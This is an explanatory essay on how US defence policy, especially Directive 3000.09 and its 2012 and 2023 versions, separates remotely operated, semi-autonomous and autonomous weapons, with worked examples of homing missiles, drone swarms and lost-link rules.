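# How militaries and regulators have drawn the line between remote operation and autonomy

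## Remote control, automation and autonomy: the basic distinctions

Armed forces and regulators apply different rules to a machine depending on how much of its work a person does. A remotely operated machine is actively controlled by somebody who is not on board. The best-known military example is the armed drone, whose pilot may sit on another continent and fly it over a satellite link. An autonomous machine performs some task without such control. The same aircraft is often both, because it has to act by itself when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the connection to its pilot (a "lost link"). Engineers partly solved the problem of lost links years ago by programming drones to fly home. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed automatic take-off, landing and return to base among the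 proven functions that the Pentagon was using too little.

A drone can be remotely operated for one task and autonomous for another during the same flight. A rule that distinguishes remote operation from autonomy therefore has to specify the task. For weapons, the relevant tasks are the steps of an attack.

### The steps of an attack

Military writers call the path from spotting a target to striking it the "kill chain", and they count its steps differently. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, uses three: identifying, tracking and engaging. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, quotes a government paper that adds selection. With the search at the start and the damage check at the end, there are six:

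- Find: a sensor picks up an object, such as a vehicle on a road.
- Identify: a person or a computer works out what the object is, for instance a tank and not a tractor.
- Track: a sensor keeps hold of the vehicle's position while it moves.
- Select: a person or a computer picks this vehicle out for attack.
- Engage: the weapon uses force against it.
- Assess: somebody checks what the strike did and whether to strike again.

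A machine can take over any one of these steps while people keep the rest. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition (a weapon that flies over an area until a target turns up and then crashes into it), an operator did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. The guidance system then followed the selected target, and could keep following it even if the data link failed. The Altius drones that the US company Anduril makes recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate in groups, but according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive that Just Security cites, an operator still decides whether to attack or abort. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy has been able to carry out every step on board, from detecting radar transmitters to attacking and destroying them.

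Machines can also do part of the work before any weapon is in the air. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the Pentagon's Maven Smart System as software for intelligence and targeting. An ordinary crewed aircraft may then drop the bomb. This kind of delegation is likely to grow. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows AI a larger role in designating targets.

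Few people object when a machine finds or tracks something, and radar has done both for decades. Selecting and engaging a target involve the decision to use force, so most military definitions focus on those two steps. However, these steps depend on the earlier ones. When an operator approves a strike on an object that software has labelled a tank, the operator has selected the target but relied on the software to identify it.

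### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Engineers describe machines that work without direct human control as automatic, automated or autonomous, but the terms have no agreed boundaries. "Automatic" usually describes a fixed response to a fixed trigger, as in a thermostat or a landmine. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, applies "automated" to a function that a human once performed and a device now performs independently. An autopilot is automated in this sense, however simple or complex it is. "Autonomous" usually implies that a machine senses its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action, within limits that its designers set.

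People use the word "autonomy" in ways that cross even these loose boundaries. The Defense Science Board recalled that engineers first applied it to the fly-ball governor, a mechanical device that regulated steam engines. The Board counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which would include an automatic landing. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence website, observed that "autonomous robot" may mean a Roomba vacuum cleaner to one person and a Terminator to another. A law that regulated "autonomous machines" without defining the term would leave it unclear which of these it covered.

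### In, on and out of the loop

People debating weapons often describe a person's place in a loop instead of calling the weapon remote-controlled, automated or autonomous. The loop is the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. If a person is in the loop, the weapon attacks only what that person has selected. If the person is on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If the person is out of the loop, the weapon needs no human intervention once activated. The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases, in order, to the US policy categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapon systems.

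The "loop" terms correspond only loosely to the line between remote operation and autonomy. In US policy, a weapon that an operator supervises and can stop is still autonomous, because the machine chooses the target. The main boundary is therefore between "in the loop" and "on the loop". The phrase "in the loop" also suggests more human control than the category requires. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that a person has picked. After picking the target, that person may have no further part in what the missile does.

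The phrases also do not always describe the hardware. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive described a practice that puts the operator in the loop. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how soldiers use them. A new order could move such a weapon from one category to another without any change to the machine.

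### Three ways of drawing the line

Most of the rules that separate remote operation from autonomy rely on one of three tests, or on a mixture of them.

The location test classifies a system by whether the person is on board, at a distant control station, or nowhere in particular. Its main advantage is that an outsider can usually check the answer. It also captures practical differences, such as whether there is a link an enemy could jam. But it is little help in determining who makes the decisions, because a drone with nobody on board may have a pilot who controls every movement or no pilot at all.

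The task test depends on which task people have handed over. US policy applies this test to weapons, where the tasks are selecting and engaging targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers armed platforms whether the operator is remote or on board, and excludes unarmed platforms however autonomous they are. Evidence for the test is hard to obtain because the relevant facts lie in software settings and operating procedures. After a 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer disputed this, and photographs of the drone could not show who was right.

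The sophistication test judges a machine by whether it can learn, plan or cope with surprises. It dominates public discussion and much of engineering. It does not reliably show who decides on an attack, because a simple machine can select and engage targets without human intervention, while a very advanced one may require human approval. The threshold for sophistication also shifts quickly as advanced software becomes ordinary.

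The tests can give quite different results for the same machine:

| Machine | Location test | Task test (select and engage) | Sophistication test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose distant pilot chooses the target and fires | Remotely operated | Not autonomous | Varies with the onboard software |
| Munition that hunts radar transmitters by itself | Nobody on board | Autonomous | Low |
| Gun on a crewed warship that shoots down incoming missiles by itself | Crewed | Autonomous, and operator-supervised if the crew can stop it | Fairly low |
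| Unarmed survey drone that plans its own route using AI | Nobody on board | Outside the test, since it attacks nothing | High |

### The numbered scales and the case against them

People often use numbered levels to rank machines by sophistication, although the best-known scale did not begin as such a ranking. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better, such as improvising and exercising judgment, and what machines do better, such as responding quickly and applying great force smoothly. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the popular view by the 1970s was that a system either was automated or was not, and the idea of levels arose to counter it. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which introduced the scale, was about undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that a person controls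 from a distance.

Their scale has ten levels. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens printed in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1, lays out the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts without consulting the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8 and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person altogether. For weapons the important step is from level 5 to level 6, where the computer no longer needs approval to act. This is close to the difference between having a person "in" the loop and "on" it.

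A control system under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s illustrates the kind of work the scale described. An operator taught a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by moving the arm and pressing buttons. The computer then repeated the routine alone, turning the nut, pulling on it and measuring the resistance. If the force exceeded a set value, the nut was still on the bolt, and the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, the computer returned control to the operator, who could also interrupt at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Because control passed between the operator and the computer within one small job, a single number for the whole system would not describe it well, though one could describe the system at a given moment.

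Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with part of this problem by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and giving each stage its own level of automation. A targeting system could then score high on analysis and low on action. The stages correspond roughly to finding, identifying, selecting and engaging a target.

By 2012 the US armed services had spent considerable time and money on defining autonomy and its levels. The Defense Science Board reviewed many of the studies the Pentagon had funded and advised it to abandon levels. The Board argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how people and computers work together. It also argued that a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and that each can divide the labour differently. An aircraft may navigate by itself while a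 person operates its camera, so it sits at two levels at once. In the Board's view, planners had misread Sheridan's work by treating his vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given time as a series of stages for machines to advance through.

The Board thought that this mistake caused practical problems, including brittle designs and extra staff to fill the gaps. It reported that planners had expected to keep about 20 patrols of unmanned aircraft running, but demand rose to 85, around the clock, and it was not unusual for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The Board proposed that designers replace levels with a statement of which functions go to the computer and which to a person, for each phase of a mission and for each rank of user from the vehicle operator to the mission commander.

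This advice is persuasive as engineering but less useful to a regulator. The Pentagon had asked the Board to find ways of using autonomy more aggressively, and the Board wanted to calm fears of uncontrolled machines. It stressed that people supervise every system to some degree, and compared machines to soldiers, who never act with complete independence either. But a system can be supervised "to some degree" without anyone having chosen its target, and a lawyer or commander may need to establish whether someone did. Four months after the report, in November 2012, the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Numbered levels are still used elsewhere, most visibly to classify self-driving cars.

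### What depends on the classification

In the United States, the distinction most directly affects how a weapon is approved. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon system needs the consent of three senior officials before formal development and three before fielding, with exceptions mainly for supervised defensive systems. A semi-autonomous system does not need this extra review. Developers therefore have a reason to call their systems semi-autonomous, and Just Security warns that contractors will use whatever terms win contracts.

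Whether a weapon is classed as remotely operated, automated or autonomous has a limited effect on its legality. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the law of war binds the people who use a weapon in any of these categories. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check that any new weapon is lawful, including a remotely operated one. The classification would matter far more under a ban on autonomous weapons, which about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have demanded.

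Responsibility is harder to settle. If an operator picks out one tank and destroys it, there is little doubt that the decision was the operator's. But suppose a commander approves an attack on a formation of tanks, the formation scatters, and a swarm of drones searches the area for vehicles that seem to have belonged to it. According to Just Security, if the swarm then strikes unlawfully, it is unclear whether, or how, the commander would be answerable.

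The Department of Defense puts foreign sales of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons through the same security and disclosure procedures, so the distinction matters less for exports than for approval. International control lists for drones give more weight to range and payload than to autonomy. A long-range drone that a pilot steers throughout its flight can therefore face tighter export controls than a short-range one that finds its own targets.

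## The "select and engage" test in US Directive 3000.09

The United States applies the task test to weapons through Directive 3000.09, an internal order that binds every part of the Department of Defense but no other agency. The latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update it, but no new text was public at the start of December. The directive sorts weapons into categories and attaches duties to them. It does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters from Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets.

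The categories depend on what the operator does and hardly at all on how advanced the machine is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen, gives two examples. It discusses the previous version of the directive, which had the same threshold. In 2020 a Pentagon official said he wanted future hypersonic missiles to use AI to improve how they fly. That kind of autonomy is irrelevant under the directive because it does not involve selecting a target. The Israeli Harpy is decades old and needs no machine learning, but it circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match. Its manufacturer acknowledges that it is an autonomous weapon.

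### How the definitions fit together

The Department of Defense defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from its operator. The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which are designed to let the operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs but do not need the operator's consent to begin one.

A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" a single target or specific target group that an operator has selected. After that selection, it can finish an attack without further human action, as an autonomous weapon can. The difference is whether a person has already chosen the target.

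The directive defines "target selection" as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", so a machine can identify targets without selecting them. Selection happens only when a person or machine marks a target for attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and steer itself onto the target.

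A "specific target group" is a discrete group, and the directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. An operator who chooses such a group has selected a target. Choosing a general class of targets, such as tanks, or a type, such as one model of tank, does not count as selection.

The directive does not define "engage". It covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic or non-kinetic, so a weapon can fall under it without firing a projectile. It defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so a computer program that picks a target cannot count as the operator who selected it.

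The remaining term, "remotely operated platform", covers any land, air, sea or space vehicle that somebody elsewhere actively controls, regardless of who chooses the targets. A remotely operated aircraft could carry a semi-autonomous missile, and a pilot in a cockpit could release an autonomous munition. US weapons policy therefore contrasts "autonomous" with "semi-autonomous", and "remotely operated" with "operated by onboard personnel".

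### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous capabilities in cyberspace
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by wire or laser
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions would follow from the definitions anyway. An unguided shell cannot select a target, and a person who steers a missile by wire has chosen where it goes. Mines are harder to explain on that basis. An armed mine explodes when triggered, without any further human act, and a lawyer could fairly argue that it selects and engages its victim. The directive excludes mines by name, so nobody applying it has to decide the question. It also excludes malicious software that finds and disables machines by itself, which raises the same question.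 An exclusion shows only that the Pentagon did not want this policy to govern a device, not that people control the device more closely.

The most contested exclusion has become the one for systems that are not weapon systems, because it appears to exempt software that helps choose targets but carries no explosive. *Defining Autonomy*, the 2026 CSIS paper, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security raises a similar doubt about what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out multi-step actions for a commander. It is unclear which of the Pentagon's categories would cover such agents.

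The directive also largely does not cover early research, although such research is not on the list. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the policy did not cover science and technology work, which Breaking Defense explained as laboratory projects, early prototypes and field experiments. The most advanced American programmes were still at this stage then, including the Air Force's planned robotic wingmen and the Navy's uncrewed ships.

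### Missiles that find their target after launch

Many ordinary missiles seem not to meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. A fighter pilot may fire at an enemy aircraft that is too far away for the missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, to detect. The missile flies towards where the target should be, switches on the seeker and locks on to what it finds. By then the pilot may have turned for home. Lipton (2023), in the New York Times, gives the AIM-120 air-to-air missile and the Harpoon anti-ship missile as examples of "fire and forget" weapons with limited autonomy of this sort.

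The Department of Defense expressly classes a "lock-on-after-launch" munition as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only what the operator selected. The "acquisition basket" is the space within which the seeker can detect and lock on to something when it switches on. If the pilot has chosen a particular aircraft, and has timed and aimed the shot so that only this aircraft should be in the basket, the missile carries out the pilot's choice when it locks on.

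The missile is semi-autonomous because of what the crew knew and did before firing, not because of the missile itself, since its seeker would lock on just as readily to an airliner that strayed into the basket. Another Just Security article illustrates this with a missile that the US Navy wanted for attacking Soviet ships beyond the horizon. The Navy had no good way to give the missile the ships' locations, which would have made it a homing missile. Without that information, it was a "wide-area search-and-destroy" weapon, and officers would not have known where to fire it.

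The rule is sensible, but it requires only that the procedures maximise a probability. The directive does not specify how high that probability must be, how large the basket may be or how old the crew's information may be. The rule is easy to apply to a short-range missile fired at a visible aircraft but much harder to apply to a munition that spends an hour searching for one particular lorry, although the munition's makers could describe it in the same words as the missile.

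Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive also does not depend on whether people can stop its attack. A ship's defensive gun is autonomous because it selects its own targets, even though the crew can switch it off while it is firing at incoming missiles. Homing munitions are only semi-autonomous, although they generally cannot be recalled after launch. Lipton quotes the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre comparing them to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect".

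### Ability and intention

The directive's two main definitions overlap because a weapon counts as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what somebody intends it to do. A drone that can find and attack tanks on its own, but whose users require it to wait for a person's approval before each strike, fits both definitions.

Commentators read the definitions differently. Allen's CSIS commentary treats the ability to select and engage targets as the critical feature. Just Security calls a weapon fully autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to do so, but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system does not require authorization. The rest of the directive mostly supports Just Security's reading. The Pentagon exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review if it has no mode of operation in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon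 system". The directive's flow chart also separates out weapons that are "only intended to be used" semi-autonomously. Where the two definitions conflict, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on how it is intended to function.

A test based on ability alone would be too broad. Read literally, it would cover the Harpoon, since a crew could fire one towards an empty stretch of sea and let it lock on to the first ship it met. Even the usual reading is broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, points out that it includes the close-in guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview from March 2026, Horowitz said that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

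Intention has the opposite weakness, because people can change it and outsiders cannot see it. The directive does not specify whose intention counts, and a manufacturer, a military service and a commander in the field may each have a different one. In practice, the intention that counts is probably the one officials record. The Department of Defense requires them to document their finding that a weapon is exempt from senior review, which they should do before formal development and again before fielding.

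A weapon that could act alone but goes into service with a person approving each strike counts as semi-autonomous. It does not need senior review, but it still has to pass testing and a legal review, and its operators still need training. If its makers add a second mode in which it is meant to attack without a person's approval, the whole weapon needs senior review, even if soldiers would rarely use that mode. Commanders in the field may not decide on their own to stop approving each strike, because they must use the weapon as it was authorized and need specific permission to go further.

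A lost link can show whether a drone really needs approval to attack, because two designs that behave the same with a good connection may behave differently without one. Suppose the drone has found a tank and is waiting for approval when jamming cuts its connection. The 2023 directive has no separate rule for this situation, so the drone's classification depends on the definitions. If the designers programmed it to turn back or keep waiting, it remains semi-autonomous. If they programmed it to attack after thirty seconds without a reply, it has a mode in which it is intended to select and engage targets by itself, so it needs senior review.

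### One drone in four settings

A hypothetical drone shows how the definitions can classify the same machine differently depending on how its operator uses it. The drone is small, carries an explosive charge and destroys itself on impact. It has a camera, a data link and software that can tell a tank from a lorry.

| Setting | What the operator chooses | What the drone does alone | Result under the directive |
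|---|---|---|---|
| Steered to impact | One vehicle, and the drone's path all the way to it | Keeps itself stable in the air | Outside the directive |
| Steered, then homing | One vehicle, seen on the video feed | Follows the vehicle and dives onto it | Semi-autonomous |
| Sent against one convoy | A particular convoy that a scout has reported | Finds the convoy, picks a lorry and hits it | Semi-autonomous |
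| Sent to find any tank | An area and a type of target | Searches, picks a tank and hits it | Autonomous |

When the operator steers the drone all the way, it is a manually guided munition, which the directive excludes. A reusable drone that dropped a bomb and flew home would instead be an armed, remotely operated platform, and the directive would apply to any autonomous or semi-autonomous functions in its weapons.

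Homing on a vehicle that the operator has picked is terminal guidance, which the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows. The weapon remains semi-autonomous if the link fails during the dive, or if the software loses the vehicle behind a wall and locks on to the one beside it. The Department of Defense would call the second case an "unintended engagement", which is a failure of the weapon or its use and does not change the weapon's category.

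In the convoy attack, the drone decides which lorry to destroy. Under the directive it is enough that the operator selected the group, though most people would say the drone selected the target. A particular convoy closely resembles the directive's example of a particular tank formation. As with homing missiles, the people who send the drone must also have good grounds for expecting it to find this convoy and no other.

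The drone that hunts for any tank is autonomous because the operator has not chosen a particular tank or specific group of tanks. Giving the operator a video feed and an abort button would make it operator-supervised, but it would still be autonomous and still need senior approval, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover defence against attacks, not searches for enemy tanks. If the drone had to send a picture and wait for the operator to approve the target, it would become semi-autonomous again.

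The boundary between the last two settings is less firm than the table suggests. Suppose a scout counts ten tanks in a valley and the operator wants to destroy all ten. The instruction "attack any tank in the valley" specifies only a type and an area, but for the moment it covers the same ten vehicles as "attack that formation". The operator could argue, by analogy with the homing missile, that the drone is semi-autonomous as long as no other tank is likely to be there. For the same drone, that argument is strong a minute after the count but weak three hours later if a road runs through the valley, because the operator's knowledge is then out of date.

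### When the chosen formation scatters

Just Security's example of the scattering tank formation, which made it hard to say whether the commander was answerable, also shows this weakness most clearly. A brigade launches its drone swarm 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected the tanks, and at launch the attack seems to meet the definition of a specific target group. The question is whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one once they have split up.

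The answer depends on what the brigade selected. If it selected those particular vehicles, each one arguably remains a selected target wherever it goes, and the swarm is still semi-autonomous. If it selected a formation, that target no longer exists, and the drones are looking for individual tanks that nobody selected. The definition supports both readings, since a "discrete group" consists of its members, but an observer can also tell it apart from its surroundings. Just Security leans towards the stricter view, suggesting that a search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed inside the area the brigade sent them to.

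A better test is whether the drones can tell these tanks from others. If a reconnaissance aircraft has kept every tank in view since the formation broke up, and passes their positions to the swarm, the drones are pursuing vehicles that people chose. If the drones can only recognise a model of tank, they will attack any tank of that model, including one from another unit that was never in the formation. They are then no different from the drone sent to find any tank in an area. Limiting the search area reduces the risk of a mistake, but it doesn't change the fact that no person chose the individual tanks.

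A separate Department of Defense design rule could help. It requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of commanders and operators, or else to stop or obtain further input from an operator. Designers could apply this rule when a formation breaks up. The drones would report that the group had gone, and an operator would choose again. If jamming made that impossible, the drones would abandon the attack. But a commander who expects tanks to scatter may intend the drones to hunt them down, and stopping would then go against that intention. The rule keeps a weapon within its orders, but it does not establish whether those orders selected a target.

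Timing is also a problem, because officials classify a weapon before soldiers use it, but the formation breaks up during an attack. If a swarm classified as semi-autonomous keeps hunting, it may operate as an autonomous weapon for several minutes. The directive makes senior commanders responsible for preventing such use without specific approval, but a commander may not know that the tanks have dispersed. Just Security notes that the repeated word "particular" suggests that "any armored vehicle" or "any hostile soldier" would be too broad a group. It calls on the Pentagon to explain how narrowly a group must be defined.

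### The supposed "human in the loop" requirement

The directive does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, and the phrase does not appear in it. Many people, including senior officers, have believed otherwise, and Allen's CSIS commentary collected examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, insisted on a human decision before any lethal attack on a person and thought this was well within current policy. Breaking Defense, reporting Murray's remarks, described his position as official policy. Pelini's mistake was more surprising, because Allen found that the policy permitted the counter-drone uses in question and even exempted them from senior review.

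The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander who studied an area, concluded that the only radars there belonged to the enemy, set a time limit and then released a weapon like the Harpy might meet the standard without ever seeing the radar it destroyed. A 2018 US government paper explained that what is "appropriate" can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is deliberate, but it makes the standard hard to enforce, because there is some argument for almost any arrangement.

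Horowitz (2025) tried to correct the misunderstanding in *Autonomous Weapon Systems: No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled*. In June 2026, after the White House had ordered the update, an unnamed defence official repeated the misunderstanding in a statement to the news site NOTUS. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the official said the directive's position is that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities.

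The official's statement misdescribes the directive, which defines a class of weapons that need no further intervention by an operator once activated and sets out how officials can approve them. The official may have used "in the loop" loosely, to mean that some person always decides to deploy the weapon and answers for it. The same statement placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, which agrees with the directive. But in that loose sense, a soldier who lays a mine is also in the loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes one kind of weapon from another.

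The official may instead have been describing American practice, where the evidence is mixed. Allen reported in 2022 that no part of the Department had tried to put a weapon through the senior review. In 2026, Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, although the Pentagon has not directly denied it. However, Horowitz includes the US military among those that have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s. So even as a description of practice, "always" is true only if "in the loop" covers weapons that can fire without an operator's approval.

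Members of Congress who took the statement at face value could conclude that a safeguard already exists. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could usefully add a law making people central to decisions about the use of force.

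## How the US text changed between 2012 and 2026

The Pentagon has published two main versions of Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012 and 25 January 2023. A third was due in September 2026. Both published versions use the same "select and engage" threshold and require "appropriate levels of human judgment". The 2023 revision mainly changed the terms around that threshold. It also dropped a rule about drones that lose contact with their operators.

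### From "unmanned" to "remotely operated"

In 2012 the Department of Defense used the term "unmanned platform" for any vehicle without its human operator on board. The 2023 term, "remotely operated platform", also requires that somebody elsewhere be actively controlling the vehicle. A drone that flies a programmed route with nobody at the controls was an unmanned platform in 2012, but it is not a remotely operated one under the 2023 text. Nobody operates it from on board either, so it fits neither of the two kinds of platform that the 2023 directive names.

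This gap has little practical effect because the directive mentions the two kinds of platform only as examples of what it covers. In one exemption, the drafters wanted to include vehicles without an active pilot, so they wrote "remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" instead.

A bigger weakness of the new term is that a drone's status can change in mid-flight, because its operator may control it for only part of the flight. Read literally, the 2023 definition stops applying when jamming cuts the link, so a safety rule for "remotely operated platforms" could lapse just when it was needed. A sensible lawyer would probably avoid that result by asking how people normally operate the drone. The 2012 term did not raise this problem, because a drone has nobody on board from take-off to landing. The most important rule that used the 2012 term was about lost links.

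The 2023 version also removed "human" from "human operator" and renamed "human-supervised" weapons "operator-supervised". Both versions define an operator as a person, so the new wording does not let software act as the operator. The definition did widen slightly, from somebody who operates a weapon system to somebody who operates a platform or a weapon system. If one person steers an armed drone while a colleague handles its missiles, both now count as operators, and presumably either can select the target.

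### Choosing a target

In 2012, the US text defined selecting a target as determining that it "is to be engaged". Since 2023, it has defined it as identifying a target "for engagement", which sounds less like a decision to attack and more like something a camera and software could do. If software marks a lorry as a suitable target and an operator approves the strike, the operator clearly selected the lorry under the 2012 wording, because only the operator determined that the weapon should attack it. Under the 2023 wording, somebody could argue that the software selected the lorry and the operator merely agreed.

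That argument would probably fail, because both versions allow a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets and point them out, provided that a person keeps control over "the decision to select" them. The weapon in this example is therefore semi-autonomous under both. But the glossary entry for target selection no longer describes it as a decision, so a legislature that copied only that entry would leave out the idea that selecting a target is a decision.

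A more important change is that the 2023 text defines a "specific target group", a phrase the 2012 directive left undefined. Under the 2012 directive, a developer could have argued that all tanks of one model formed a specific group, so a munition sent to find any of them was attacking targets its operator had selected and counted as semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition excludes general classes of targets and types of target, which was a new restriction for any programme that had relied on the looser reading.

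The 2023 version also changed the wording on weapons that target people. Both versions exempt some supervised defensive weapons from senior review. In 2012 the exemption applied "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", and in 2023 it applies only to "materiel targets", which broadly means equipment. Both wordings exempt a gun that shoots down incoming rockets but not one that fires at soldiers approaching a fence. A crewed attack boat counts as equipment, so the 2023 exemption can cover a weapon that fires at one, even with people aboard.

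Neither phrase prohibits weapons that target people. A weapon outside the exemption needs approval from senior officials. But without the 2012 phrase, the directive no longer explicitly mentions machines that select people as targets.

Several smaller amendments alter what designers and officials have to do:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and training | Must "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | Must provide "sufficient confidence" that they will | Replaces a guarantee with a level of confidence |
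| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints | A weapon that cannot stay within the intended area must stop or obtain fresh instructions |
| Unintended engagement | Force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target | Force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target | A shot that misses the wrong target can count, and so does the commander's intention |
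| Technology and data | No general requirement to be explainable | Must be transparent, auditable and explainable to relevant staff | Makes it harder to approve software that nobody can examine |
| Systems that are not weapon systems | Not on the list of exclusions | Expressly excluded | Strengthens the case that separate targeting software falls outside the directive |
| Weapons that may need senior review | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | Autonomous, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode | A purely semi-autonomous weapon never needs it |

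### The lost-link rule

The directive that the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected. An administrative update in 2017 kept the requirement.

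The rule still let a drone that had lost its link fly home, wait for the signal to return, or finish an attack on a target its operator had picked. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, but each drone could correct its course after losing the radio signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate by itself. The US directive did not bind Ukraine, but its lost-link rule would have let a drone choose among targets in the group its operator had selected, though not move on to another group if it found the first already destroyed.

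Although the rule used the word "must", it was not an absolute ban. A weapon intended for use outside the rule could still go ahead if senior officials reviewed and approved it.

The 2023 directive has no equivalent sentence. It mentions degraded communications only once, in a list of things that can cause a "failure". Its closest substitute is the rule that a weapon intended to be autonomous in any mode needs senior review, unless another exemption applies.

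If designers deliberately program a drone to look for new targets after losing its link, it needs senior approval under both versions, so the drafters could reasonably have thought the old sentence redundant for this case. The newer rule is also broader, since it applies to weapons on crewed ships and aircraft as well as on drones.

The 2012 and 2023 texts differ on drones that attack autonomously by accident. Suppose a drone's designers want an operator to approve every target, but they include a routine that locks on to the nearest similar vehicle whenever the video feed drops out, so that the drone can keep tracking a lorry the operator has already picked. Jamming then cuts the link before the operator has picked anything, and the drone locks on to a lorry and destroys it. Under the 2012 text, the design broke an explicit rule, whatever the designers intended. Under the 2023 text, the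 drone is exempt from senior review and the attack counts as a failure, because nobody intended the drone to be autonomous in any mode.

The Department of Defense still requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the 2023 revision defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The 2012 text had a similar general duty and also included the lost-link rule. For accidents of this kind, the 2023 revision replaced a fixed requirement with a judgment about acceptable risk.

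The old rule was also easier to check. A tester could put an unselected vehicle in front of the drone, switch off the radio and see whether the drone attacked it, and the result would not depend on anybody's intentions. The Pentagon requires realistic testing against enemy countermeasures and can still run this trial, but an attack on the vehicle would no longer be enough to show that the drone needed senior review.

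Another amendment fills part of the gap. The 2012 text required a weapon that could not complete an engagement within the intended time to stop or "seek" further input from an operator. The 2023 text replaced "seek" with "obtain". A drone without a link can send a request but cannot receive an answer, so the new wording requires it to stop. However, this requirement applies only if the drone cannot finish its engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended. A drone that loses its link and finds a new tank a minute later, inside the permitted area, may be within those limits.

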